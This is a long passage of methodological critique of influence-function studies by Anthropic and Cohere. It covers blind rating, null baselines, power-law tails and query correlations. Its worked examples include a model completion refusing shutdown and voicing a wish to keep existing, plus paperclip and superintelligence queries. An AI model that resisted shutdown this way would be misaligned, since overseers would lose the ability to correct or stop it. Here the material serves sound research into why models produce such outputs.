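where *X* is the number of documents the rater calls relevant and *p* is the probability that the rater would call a random document relevant. For a strict label that fits 10 per cent of random documents, the result is about 0.0000004, or less than one in a million. For a lenient label that fits 60 per cent, it is about 17 per cent, or one in six. The same eight documents are overwhelming evidence in the first case and hardly any in the second.

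A reader can't work out *p*, the share of random documents that a label fits, from the top documents, however long the list is. If a label fits 80 per cent of random documents, it will fit about 80 of any hundred, including the top hundred. For the largest Anthropic model, workers found some connection in 41 of 42 pairs. If they would have found one for 90 per cent of random passages, a result at least that high would occur about 7 per cent of the time, treating the pairs as independent, and at 50 per cent it would be practically impossible. The instructions and the answers make a high *p* plausible, but nobody has measured it.

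### Rating documents blind

The remedy is to mix random documents with the top ones and not tell raters which are which. Someone has to write down what counts as relevant before opening the top list. For the shutdown query, the rule might be that a character faces the end of its existence and wants to go on. This rule includes Hal and excludes the truck, but whoever writes it must also decide in advance whether to include cases like an ill person who gets through the day.

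The developer draws, say, 100 documents from the top of the ranking and 100 at random from the same candidate set, removes the scores and ranks, and shuffles the documents. At least two people separately rate each document's relevance to the query, knowing that many may be unrelated to it. The developer reveals which documents came from the top of the ranking only after the raters have finished.

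If raters call 80 of 100 top documents relevant and 60 of 100 random ones, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32. With ten documents in each group, eight against six would give the same difference, but the standard error would also be 20 points. Ten printed documents are therefore too few for this test unless raters rarely call random documents relevant.

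Another version needs no definition of relevance. A rater sees the query beside one top document and one random document and guesses which is the top one. Random guesses would be right half the time. If raters do much better than that, they can recognise the top documents, possibly through connections that nobody had thought to define, but the result doesn't show which connection they used. They might only be noticing shared words, which is one reason to also use harder comparisons than random documents.

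Blind rating would add little work to either study, since reading a few hundred passages takes little effort compared with scoring millions. If the corpus is private, the developer has to run the test, but it could publish the criterion and the verdicts without releasing the texts. Outsiders can try a rough version by comparing passages from a public web crawl with the shutdown query. The mix of texts would differ from Anthropic's, but they would at least learn how readily they see a will to survive in such passages.

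### Patterns that do not carry over

Raters can agree on a pattern that really is there and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes such a case in an earlier language model. To work out what a neuron does, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most strongly. If those sentences share a pattern, researchers naturally infer that the neuron has learned to detect it.

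The top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT suggested a connection with song titles in one dataset, but had nothing to do with the meanings of song titles in another, made up of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. Many neurons had consistent, interpretable patterns within each dataset, but a neuron's pattern could change between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the fact that common corpora cover only a small part of possible English. They recommend using several datasets.

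*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a later paper about a different illusion, attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this account, each dataset showed part of what the neuron does. Blind raters would probably have confirmed the pattern in each dataset, and the mistake was to treat that pattern as the neuron's whole function.

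This problem affects influence rankings less in one respect, because they concern a particular training corpus, and a large random sample represents that corpus better than a narrow dataset represents English. But just as a neuron can respond to several things, a long completion can contain several. The shutdown refusal includes an expression of regret, a refusal to consent, a claim to enjoy learning and a few repeated stock phrases. Fiction might score high because of one of these and legal argument because of another, so the theme of the top-ranked documents could depend on which kinds of text are in the candidate set.

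A developer can check for this by ranking fiction, forums and other sources separately. The developer can also split the candidate set randomly in half, have readers propose a theme from the top documents in one half, and have blind raters look for that theme in the other. Grosse and colleagues proposed the theme of a desire to go on living after seeing the passages it describes. They had scored 10 million sequences, so they could have tested the theme on passages they hadn't used to come up with it.

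## Comparing the top documents with a null baseline

A ranking has a top even when its scores are random. Suppose the influence scores of 5 million documents, the size of Cohere's candidate set, were pure noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The *k*-th highest score would then lie near the value *t* at which

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr) = k$$

Here *t* is the number of standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(*t*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *t*. The 500th-highest score would be near 3.7, the 100th near 4.1 and the 10th near 4.6. The highest would average about 5.2.

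A document picked in advance would have about a one in 10 million chance of scoring 5.2 or more, so a reader would be right to take such a score seriously. But that score is normal for the top document in a ranking. The first document would also outscore the 500th by nearly 40 per cent, even though neither had anything to do with the query. Scoring more documents raises the highest noise score, which would average about 5.3 with 10 million documents, as in Anthropic's main scans.

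Real influence scores have more extreme values than Gaussian noise, so 5.2 is not a threshold for a meaningful score. A document with an extreme score can also be irrelevant. When Ruis and colleagues asked their larger model for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), the most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse over a Pacific island in 1946. They suspect noise in the scores. This was the only query with an unrelated document in first place, though they noticed other seemingly irrelevant documents in the larger model's rankings.

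### The available baselines

Judging a list of top documents requires a null baseline, meaning the documents or scores one would see if the query and documents were not related as claimed. Several baselines are possible, and they rule out different explanations for what the list contains.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | Extra cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents from the candidate set | Documents of this kind are common everywhere | Reading or labelling a few hundred documents, or many more if the kind is rare |
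| Top documents for unrelated queries | These documents rank high whatever the query | Almost none if one pass scored all the queries |
| Bottom documents for the same query | These documents have large effects in both directions | Almost none |
| Word-matching search | The documents merely share words with the query | A text index, but no gradients |
| Plain gradient similarity | The list would look the same without the curvature correction | Little computation, but more memory for query gradients |
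| Untrained model | The list reflects the texts and the network's design, not what the model learned | Another pass over the documents, though a sample is enough |
| Smaller trained model | Any language model would favour these documents | Another pass, cheaper than the first |

For a fair comparison, random documents must come from the same candidate set as the top ones. The illness dialogue in the Anthropic study, for example, came from the 10,000 sequences that passed the word-matching filter. These sequences are more likely than ordinary web pages to mention existing, continuing or ending, so the random documents should come from the other 9,999.

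A word-matching search is most useful for testing claims about abstraction or procedures. The influential documents for Cohere's slope questions include a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line and a multiple-choice exercise on the slope formula. A search for "slope", "line" and "points" might well find both. If it did, readers would learn little from their high rank except that the corpus contains pages about slopes. Ruis and colleagues do not report such a search.

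Plain gradient similarity compares the gradients of the document and the query without the inverse Hessian. The influence ranking uses the same document gradients, so a developer can get both rankings from one pass. The limit is memory, which already restricted how many questions Ruis and colleagues could ask. They compared the two methods in fine-tuning experiments, but not for the pretraining documents they ask readers to interpret.

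### Documents that rank high for every query

Some training examples have so large an effect on a model that they appear near the top of almost any ranking. The reason is visible when one writes the influence score as a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$\mathcal{I}(q,z)=\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\;\lVert\phi(z)\rVert\;\cos\bigl(\phi(q),\phi(z)\bigr)$$

Here *q* is the query, *z* is the document, and φ is the gradient of the loss on each, adjusted for curvature. The cosine measures how closely the two gradients align. The length of the query's gradient is the same for every document, so it cannot affect the ranking, but the length of the document's gradient can. A document whose gradient has length 100 and a cosine of 0.02 with the query's contributes 2 to the product. One with length 3 and a cosine of 0.5 contributes 1.5 and ranks lower, although it is far better aligned with the query.

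In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often the same training images recur as most influential in a small image classifier. They listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different training images filled the 50,000 places, so each appeared about ten times on average. Many were outliers or mislabeled, and the model gave their labels an average probability of just 0.51.

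Their remedy, relative influence, divides each score by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. With this change, 26,430 different images filled the same 50,000 places, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.93.

The recurring examples' high scores partly reflect real effects on the model. In another experiment, Barshan and colleagues retrained a classifier of handwritten digits without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence changed the model about ten times as much as removing those chosen by relative influence. An outlier may therefore affect the query, but it also affects the model's other outputs, so it does little to explain why the model gave this particular one.

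Ruis and colleagues take a similar precaution. They divide each document's influence score by the length of its gradient and rank the documents again before reading the top ones, searching them for answers or counting their sources. Their findings are therefore based on this adjusted ranking rather than on raw influence.

To check whether the correction worked, one can look for documents that the lists for unrelated queries share. Two independent lists of 100 from 5 million documents would share 0.002 documents on average, so even one shared document suggests a common cause. In examples from Ruis and colleagues, a page of trivia ranks first for the question about the tallest mountain and is in the top ten for three of the other 39 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, which the page also answers. A pest-control company's page about houseflies ranks sixth for a question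 about housefly larvae and is in no other top ten. The worksheet on the order of operations, by contrast, recurs across the arithmetic questions.

These examples suggest that the lists depend on the questions, but three documents are not a systematic comparison. Cohere could use its existing scores to count how many of the top 100 documents for each slope question also appear in the top 100 for factual questions. Anthropic could likewise look up where the Hal passage ranks when the assistant talks about something other than shutdown. If the passage ranks high then too, its ranking may have more to do with the assistant's way of speaking than with any wish to survive.

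### Rankings from an untrained model

An untrained model has the same design as the trained one but random parameters. If both produce much the same ranking of documents, the ranking cannot depend on what the trained model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test for methods that highlight the parts of an input, such as pixels, that matter to a model's output. A second test checks whether the explanations change when the model is trained on data with shuffled labels. The experiments showed that judging explanations only by eye can favour methods that produce compelling pictures but respond little to the model or its data.

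*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied the first test to rankings of training examples. The researchers trained classifiers on images, short texts and tables, then ranked the training examples by 14 different measures, once with the trained model and once with a random one. Influence functions gave two rankings with a correlation close to zero, so they passed. Some measures that compare a network's internal activations failed, with correlations above 0.7 on some datasets.

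Influence functions did much worse on another of Hanawa and colleagues' tests, which checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicted. If a model labels a picture as a cat, the top example should also be a cat. Influence functions passed 37 per cent of the time on average. Ranking examples by the cosine between raw inputs, which ignores the model, passed 67 per cent of the time, and ranking by the cosine between plain gradients passed 99.6 per cent of the time. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly because they kept selecting the few examples with extremely long gradients, whatever their class. Relative influence passed 78 per cent of the time.

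The class test measures whether an explanation would make sense to a user, so an odd example from another class may fail it and still have affected the prediction. The classifiers were also much smaller than a language model. Even so, the experiment shows that a ranking can depend entirely on the trained model while its top examples are mostly irrelevant to the query. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about methods that highlight inputs, for which passing randomization tests is necessary but not sufficient.

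A failed test can also mislead. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method may fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, such as the choice of task. It also points out that the original tests discarded the signs of the scores, which matter for methods that distinguish helpful from harmful evidence. Influence scores make this distinction, so comparisons of influence rankings should keep the signs.

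A developer could run this test without scanning 5 million documents again, because with 10,000 random documents the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01. Ruis and colleagues report no ranking from an untrained model, but comparing their two trained models is a partial substitute. If the rankings depended only on the texts, the two models would rank documents in much the same way. Their scores barely correlate, so the rankings don't depend on the texts alone, but they could still be noise.

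### The sources of Cohere's top documents

Ruis and colleagues used random draws as a baseline when they examined where influential documents came from. They counted how many of the top 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 documents came from each source, then divided each source's share of those documents by its share of the pretraining data. A result of 1 means the source is as common in that part of the ranking as in a random draw.

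For reasoning questions, the main text reports a tenfold excess of StackExchange, and that other code still has about twice its expected share in the top 50,000 documents. The appendix reports higher ratios of actual to expected share for StackExchange, 50 for the smaller model and 62 for the larger, apparently among the top 50 documents. The ratios for a collection of maths and trivia are 24 and 21. For factual questions, they are 27 and 16 for the same collection, and 5 and 6 for Wikipedia. All these ratios approach 1 further down the rankings, as expected when a list includes more of the candidate set.

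These differences are too large to be chance, but a second finding makes them harder to interpret. Ruis and colleagues find almost the same sources over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that make the completion less likely. For reasoning, StackExchange is common among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents.

A source can be over-represented at both ends of the ranking simply because its scores vary more. Suppose a source makes up 1 per cent of the candidate set and has the same average score as the others, but its scores spread 25 per cent more widely. If all the scores were Gaussian, about 67 of its documents would be in the top 500, compared with five in a random draw. The source would be 13 times over-represented at the top, and equally so at the bottom, without helping the model on average. Real scores have heavier tails, so the difference in spread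 would need to be larger to have the same effect, but a high share at the top would still not mean that the source was helpful overall.

The team also checked the documents' contents, since a file from a code dataset may contain no code. For the smaller model, they pooled the 5,000 most influential documents for the reasoning questions and took the 500 that occurred most often. They did the same for the least influential documents and drew three random sets of 500 for comparison. Code made up the vast majority of both the most and least influential sets, but only a small part of the random sets.

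This comparison, which the relevance labels lacked, supports the claim that code strongly influences these completions. It doesn't show that the influence concerns reasoning, since the control queries show a similar excess. Choosing the documents that occur most often also favours those that rank high for many questions.

### Where the answers ranked

Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for answers to reasoning questions, with factual questions as the comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The 7.4 per cent represents two answers, each with its steps in separate documents. Two out of 40 questions would be 5 per cent, so the published percentage probably refers to a smaller set.

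The answers to the reasoning questions might have been missing from the lists because they were missing from the candidate set. To test this, the team searched a random subset of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. For one of these questions, they also found a complete answer, split between two documents at ranks 896,542 and 4,997,351. The second document is close to the bottom of the ranking, so it made the completion less likely. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps in documents outside the top 500.

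The search shows that some answers were in the candidate set but ranked low, though what counts as low depends on the cut-off. For the question (5 + 4) × 2, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9 in a list of sums from a programming puzzle ranks 2,140th. It counts as a miss even though it ranks above more than 99.9 per cent of the candidate set.

The number of answers that would reach the top by chance also matters. Of the 43 documents with answers to the smaller model's reasoning steps, nine were in the top 0.02 per cent, or 1,000 documents, and 34 ranked lower. A document placed at random has a 0.02 per cent chance of landing in the top 1,000. If the 34 came from searching a tenth of the candidate set, the whole set would contain about 340 such documents, and about 0.07 of them would be expected in the top 1,000 by chance. If they came from searching a thousandth, the whole set would contain about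 34,000, and about seven would be expected there. Nine would be far more than expected by chance in the first case but close to the expected number in the second. Ruis and colleagues say only that the search covered a random subset, so readers cannot tell which case is closer.

The contrast with factual questions does not depend on this calculation. For the smaller model, the same search found 73 documents with complete factual answers, and 35 of them (nearly half) were in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with about a fifth for reasoning steps. For the larger model, the figures were 15 of 17 for factual answers and four of seven for reasoning steps. Uneven searching inflates all four shares, but it could create the difference for the smaller model only if it favoured factual questions. There is therefore good evidence that factual answers rank higher than answers to reasoning steps, but weaker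 evidence that answers to reasoning steps have no special influence.

### The slope documents

Documents that show how to calculate a slope appear 38 times in the smaller model's top-100 lists and 51 times in the larger model's, which is 1.9 and 2.6 per cent of the 2,000 places in each model's lists. Dividing each share by the base rate gives the enrichment, which shows whether the share is high. An enrichment of 1 means that these documents appear in the lists at the base rate.

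| Base rate | Slope documents in the candidate set | Expected in 2,000 random places | Enrichment, smaller model | Enrichment, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 500 | 0.2 | 190 | 255 |
| 1 per cent | 50,000 | 20 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The paper does not give the true base rate. One per cent seems much too high, because it would mean that one text in a hundred shows how to compute a slope, and Ruis and colleagues say that web pages and news dominate the pretraining data. The enrichment is therefore probably large, but readers have to guess the base rate themselves.

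A small random sample would replace the guessed base rate with an upper limit. If someone read 500 random documents and found none about calculating slopes, the base rate would be below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The observed shares would then imply at least threefold enrichment for the smaller model and fourfold for the larger. Finding none in 10,000 would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent and raise these minimums to about 60-fold and 85-fold. A keyword search could reduce the reading by first discarding documents that contain neither a formula nor any code.

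Both shares must come from the same definition and the same rater. When Command R+ labelled the top 500 documents for the smaller model's slope questions, it applied "Math that calculates the slope between two numbers" to 2,490 of the 10,000 pairs, or 25 per cent. Dividing that figure by a base rate from the team's stricter manual search would produce a very large but meaningless enrichment. In a related case, Ruis and colleagues discarded the results for the label "reasoning traces" because Command R+ applied it to almost any document. A random sample would also have exposed that problem, and it might expose labels that are too generous in less obvious ways.

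The counts are weaker evidence than they appear because the same documents recur across lists. The larger model's eight slope documents each appear in six lists on average, and the smaller model's 18 each appear in about two. Scores for different slope questions are correlated, so the 20 lists are not 20 independent tests.

How much this matters depends on the base rate. Suppose the larger model's lists overlapped so much that they contained 400 different documents instead of 2,000. With a base rate of 1 per cent, chance would put four different slope documents among them on average, and eight or more about one time in 20, so the 51 appearances would be weak evidence. With a base rate of 0.01 per cent, the average would be 0.04, and getting eight by chance would still be practically impossible.

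The overlap between the two models' lists is further evidence against luck. The smaller model's lists contain 18 slope documents and the larger model's contain eight, but at most 20 of these are different, so at least six must be in both. The larger model's lists contain at most 2,000 of the 5 million documents. If the two models' lists were unrelated, the expected number of shared slope documents would be about 0.007. The models' rankings barely agree over the whole candidate set, but both place several of the same documents that explain slopes near the top.

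This doesn't show whether the six documents rank high because of the slope questions or because they influence many kinds of completion. Cohere has already computed their ranks for the factual and control queries, and those ranks would help answer this.

### Comparisons that readers can inspect

A developer's own baseline is better than none, but readers often have to accept its result on trust. In the Cohere study, for example, readers can see that code is rare in the random sets of 500 documents, but they cannot read the documents to check the classification or test another property. The source ratios have the same limitation. A reader who suspects that StackExchange is overrepresented because its question-and-answer pages are long cannot separate the effect of length from that of source.

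The published correlations between queries are easier to check. A reader can look up any pair of questions and see whether slope questions correlate more strongly with each other than with questions about capital cities. Readers can use the example documents in the supplement to confirm that the reasoning-step answers are real, but not to estimate how common such answers are.

In the Anthropic study, the smaller model is the baseline that readers can inspect. They can compare its top ten sequences for the shutdown query with the largest model's and disagree with the developer's reading. The smaller model's list has no lonely computers, which suggests that the Hal passage does not rank highly for every language model. But both lists contain only the top-ranked sequences, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the other 10 million sequences are stories about machines that want to live.

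## Reporting the whole distribution of scores

A developer that keeps its documents private can still summarize all of their scores, which doesn't require choosing examples from 5 million of them. Summaries can show how much higher the first document scores than the 500th, what share of the total influence comes from the top-ranked documents, and whether two questions rank the corpus similarly. Both teams publish such summaries, and some of their general conclusions depend more on these than on any document text they print.

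### The tail of Anthropic's rankings

For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues took the 500 highest scores from a scan of over 5 million sequences and fitted several standard curves to them. A power law fitted best for most queries. In a power-law tail, the highest scores fall off slowly, so a few documents score far above the rest. The formula they print implies that the share of tail documents scoring *x* or more is

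$$P(X \ge x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where *x*<sub>min</sub> is the cutoff at which the tail begins and α is the exponent. A larger exponent means fewer extreme scores.

The exponent α is 2.28 for the shutdown query, 2.57 for the one about the composition of water, and 2.1 for a query in which the user tells the assistant that it now has ten times as many parameters and asks for a plan to produce paperclips. Grosse and colleagues say that the fitted curves for these three queries have an infinite standard deviation. They apply a rule that the *n*th moment, the average of the scores raised to the power *n*, is infinite when α is less than *n* + 1. The standard deviation depends on the second moment, so it is infinite when α is less than 3.

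This rule does not match the formula, which gives an infinite second moment only when α is 2 or less. All three exponents are above 2. The rule belongs to a different convention, which *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses. There, α is the exponent for the density of scores around *x*, and the share of scores above *x* falls with an exponent of α − 1. The choice of convention changes the expected number of very high scores by a factor of ten.

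| Query | Published exponent | Documents expected at ten times the cutoff, by the formula | The same, by the rule for moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, with ten times the parameters | 2.1 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Water | 2.57 | 1.3 | 13 |

The Cohere study's results suggest that the formula is right and the standard deviations are finite. Ruis and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms of score and rank for the top 500 documents of each query. The score fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.36 on average for reasoning questions, and to the power −0.45 for the steepest query on the larger model. Anthropic's three exponents correspond to powers between −0.39 and −0.48 under the formula, close to Cohere's values, but between −0.64 and −0.91 under the rule for moments, steeper than anything on Cohere's larger model. The comparison is not conclusive,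 because the models and corpora differ and the Anthropic team tested its fits with a procedure from Clauset and colleagues, who use the other convention. Measuring the slope of the lines in Anthropic's published plot would settle the matter.

The exponent matters most for estimating the scores of sequences outside the scan. Suppose the full corpus has 100 times as many sequences as the scan, and the highest score in the scan for the shutdown query is 0.1. If the power law continues beyond the scan, the highest score in the corpus would be around 0.75 using the exponent from the formula, or 3.7 using the exponent from the rule for moments. A score of 0.75 would roughly double the probability of the completion, and a score of 3.7 would multiply it by about 40.

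Grosse and colleagues extrapolated from the fitted curves to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten that scored as high as the top ten from the word-matching filter. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, roughly half the size of their main scans.

### How well the power law fits

A power law can be fitted to any set of scores, even if the scores don't follow one. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend generating many artificial datasets from the fitted curve and counting how many stray further from a power law than the real data do. If 10 per cent or fewer do, they rule out the power law.

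According to the main text of the Anthropic paper, this test fails to reject the power law, but in the appendix it rejects the power law for two of the eight queries, with *p*-values of 0.01. One of them is the water query, so its exponent of 2.57 describes a curve that the data don't follow. A third query, in which the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent, has a *p*-value of 0.10, which is on the threshold for rejection. The power law is a plausible fit for the shutdown query (*p* = 0.92) and the larger paperclip query (*p* = 0.60).

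A high *p*-value doesn't prove a power law, because another curve may fit equally well. Clauset and colleagues show that small samples from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve, can look just as straight on a logarithmic plot. The log-normal is not among the six alternatives that Grosse and colleagues list. All of its moments are finite, so its standard deviation is finite too, while a power law's can be infinite. A few documents score far above the rest whichever curve is chosen. On a line with Cohere's average steepness, the first document scores about nine times as high as the 500th, compared with about 1.4 times as high under Gaussian noise.

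### Concentrated influence from small contributions

For the 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also added up the positive scores. The top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total, depending on the query. That 1 per cent is 50,000 of 5 million sequences, so even a large share does not mean that a few sequences were responsible for the output. If all the positive scores added up to 100 nats and the top 1 per cent accounted for half, those 50,000 sequences would contribute an average of 0.001 nats each.

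These shares also need a null baseline. If the scores were Gaussian noise, the top 1 per cent of sequences would hold about 7 per cent of the positive influence, or about 10 per cent if the noise were double-exponential, which has heavier tails. A share of 52 per cent is far above either figure, but 12 per cent is not. In the Cohere study, Ruis and colleagues give the example of the top 5 per cent of positively scoring documents holding 20 per cent of the positive influence. Gaussian noise would give about 15 per cent, and double-exponential noise would give 20.

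Even the top documents contribute little when their scores are added together. Suppose a completion has an information content of 60 nats, which means the model gives it a probability of *e*<sup>−60</sup>. If ten documents each score 0.1, training on one more copy of each would add about one nat. That would make the completion about 2.7 times as likely, but it is only one of the 60 nats needed to raise the probability to 1. Scores above 0.1 are rare on Anthropic's largest model, so a short list of top documents could hardly add more than this.

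The 60 nats are the trained model's remaining loss on the completion, not the amount by which training reduced that loss. An untrained model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 650 nats on a 60-token completion. Training would then have reduced the loss by about 590 nats, and one nat from ten documents is an even smaller share of that reduction than of the 60 nats.

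But most of those 590 nats would come from learning ordinary English, and the behaviour in question may depend on a single word. Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent probability to the word that begins the refusal. If the whole nat from the ten documents applied to this word, its probability would rise to about 27 per cent. To check whether this happened, a developer could divide each score among the words of the completion. The total score covers the whole completion, and Anthropic's coloured excerpts divide the influence among the words of the training document, so neither shows the effect on a single word of the completion.

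The comparison may not work at all for very short completions. The completion to the water query is "hydrogen and oxygen", and its total loss might be less than one nat for a model that has learned the answer.

### The discarded negative scores

The shares of influence leave out every document that makes the completion less likely. Grosse and colleagues call the result a very crude measure and suspect that it understates how concentrated the influence is. Many documents may raise or lower the completion's probability more or less at random, with effects that largely cancel out. Discarding the negative scores removes the decreases that would have offset the increases.

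Suppose a small group of relevant documents adds 10 nats, while millions of others together add 20 nats and subtract 20, for no net effect. If the negative scores are removed, those millions appear to supply 20 of the remaining 30 nats. Grosse and colleagues say they know of no good way to correct this.

A document's share of the net total influence would mean little, because the net total could be close to zero. When a model reaches the minimum of its average training loss, the gradients of all the training documents sum to zero. For a given query, each influence score is a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the document's gradient, so the scores also sum to zero over the whole corpus. Real models stop short of the minimum, so their scores cancel only approximately. Publishing the distributions of positive and negative scores side by side avoids the problem. If the two tails look alike,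 much of the positive influence may be noise or may come from documents that have large effects in both directions.

### Influence per nat at Cohere

Ruis and colleagues compared reasoning with factual questions by adding up influence per nat at different depths of the ranking. Most factual questions had a higher total than the reasoning questions at every depth. Totals also varied more among the factual questions, and some were lower than those of the reasoning questions. Both differences were larger for the 35-billion-parameter model. The negative half of the ranking showed much the same pattern.

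They conclude that the models rely less on each document when reasoning and draw on a more general set. On this view, influence varies more among factual questions because a few specific documents matter for each fact, and a random sample may or may not include them. Since the larger model's factual questions were more obscure, the team repeated the comparison using only the prompts given to both models. Influence was still greater and more variable for the larger model.

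The length of the completions may explain part of the pattern. A factual answer is often one sentence, while a reasoning completion includes several lines of working and probably has more nats. Suppose a document raises the log-probability of a single phrase by 0.05. The document's influence per nat is 0.01 if the completion has 5 nats, and 0.001 if it has 50. Scores for long completions also average over many phrases, so they should vary less from one question to another.

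The control queries, whose prompts already contain the answer, don't rule this out. One includes the statement that there are 21 kids in a bus, followed by the question of how many there are. Influence per nat was higher and more variable for both sets of control queries than for the reasoning questions. This fits the view that reasoning is special, but many control completions are also very short. Cohere could compare questions with completions of the same length, or plot influence per nat against the number of nats for all 100 queries.

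### Correlations between queries

A correlation of 1 between two queries means that their scores for the 5 million documents rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 between slope questions, so the scores for one question account for about a tenth of the variance in the scores for another. The average between factual questions was 0.06 for this model and 0.03 for the larger one.

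Statistical significance is not very useful here, because with 5 million independent scores the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.0004, so even a correlation of 0.002 would be highly significant. The size of the correlation is more informative. The team compared it with the highest correlation between a question and any query of a different kind.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest correlation with another kind of query | Highest correlation |
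|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |

Only five of the 780 factual pairs passed this test for the smaller model, and none did for the larger. Correlations for linear equations averaged just 0.16, and the team attributes them mainly to superficial features. The evidence for arithmetic is stronger than for linear equations but weaker than for slopes.

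It is harder to tell what the questions share. One control query states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope. For the smaller model, this query's average correlation with the slope questions was 0.05, far below the questions' average of 0.32 with each other. The topic alone therefore can't explain the correlations. But the control removes both the calculation and its layout, because its completion has no lines substituting coordinates into a formula. A stricter control would put a finished calculation in the prompt and ask the model to copy it out.

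The team's examples show that layout matters. On the larger model, two slope completions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. On the smaller model, two slope completions with the same answer, −22, but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The highest correlation among the factual questions was 0.63, between one about the symbol for gold and one about the name for a housefly larva, which both have short answers in quotation marks. But layout isn't the only factor, since two control completions with almost identical wording, about children in a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of only 0.38.

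The formula for influence explains why the wording of the completions matters so much. Each score multiplies the document's gradient by a list of numbers *u*, which is the query gradient after the curvature adjustment. The correlation between queries 1 and 2 is therefore

$$r=\frac{u_1^{\top}\Sigma\,u_2}{\sqrt{(u_1^{\top}\Sigma\,u_1)(u_2^{\top}\Sigma\,u_2)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the document gradients, which records how their entries vary together. The documents affect the result only through Σ, so another large random sample from the same corpus would give nearly the same correlation. It measures how similar the two completions are from the model's point of view. Two completions with the same steps and layout will have a high correlation, and this doesn't reveal which documents taught the model the steps.

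Documents with extreme scores also have the most weight in this kind of correlation. According to Ruis and colleagues, the highest correlations indicate that almost all the influence of the 5 million documents is similar for the two queries. A rank correlation limits the weight of extreme scores, so it would show whether the agreement extends to ordinary documents.

The negative scores matter too. On the larger model, the scores for a control query about a line and one about two bananas on a tree had a correlation of 0.35, despite very different completions. The correlation was about 0.2 among positive scores and 0.44 among negative ones. A list of top documents would have left out the negative scores, where the relationship was stronger.

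### Steeper rankings for reasoning

One of Cohere's aggregate results fits the team's account less well, because influence on the larger model was more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Among questions it answered correctly, influence scores fell on average as rank to the power −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. Among those it answered incorrectly, the powers were −0.38 and −0.34. The smaller model showed little difference.

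The effect is small. At these averages for correct answers, the first document scores about nine times as high as the 500th for reasoning questions and seven times as high for factual ones. The team fitted the lines by least squares. Clauset and colleagues warn against this method because it can give inaccurate exponents and doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. But when they tried a similar rank-based fit on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, they got 2.49, so the fitted steepness may be roughly right.

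Ruis and colleagues suggest that noise may be responsible, because the steepest query is the slope question whose top document is about a lunar eclipse. But that document alone can't explain the steepness. The query's power is −0.45, against an average of about −0.37, and in a least-squares fit to 500 ranks, making the first score ten times larger changes the power by only about 0.025. Many other documents near the top must also have unusually high scores, whether through noise or real influence.

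They also argue that noise should affect all questions equally, so it can't easily explain a difference between slopes and facts. This is true only if noise doesn't depend on the kind of question, which nobody has tested. Cohere could divide each document's score by the length of its gradient and repeat the fits. The team describes this adjustment only for its reading of the documents. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, normalises its scores to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. Cohere could also estimate the curvature from a second set of 100,000 documents and recompute the scores. If the two rankings for the same query disagreed near the top, noise would be a good explanation.

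### Scores without the documents

A distribution of scores treats every document as separate, even if thousands contain the same text. For the query with the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top document scores only 0.009, but the same sentence recurs throughout the top 100. From the scores alone, a reader would think the influence was spread thinly over many sources, although the model has memorised one sentence from many copies. Grosse and colleagues cite the spread of influence as a sign that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of sequences, but to draw that conclusion they need to know that the sequences are different texts. A developer could group near-duplicates and publish each group's total score.

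High scores can also come from worthless text. For one paperclip query, the sequence shown for Anthropic's smallest model repeats the word "paper" hundreds of times and scores 0.910. In a list of scores, it would look like the best evidence for that query.

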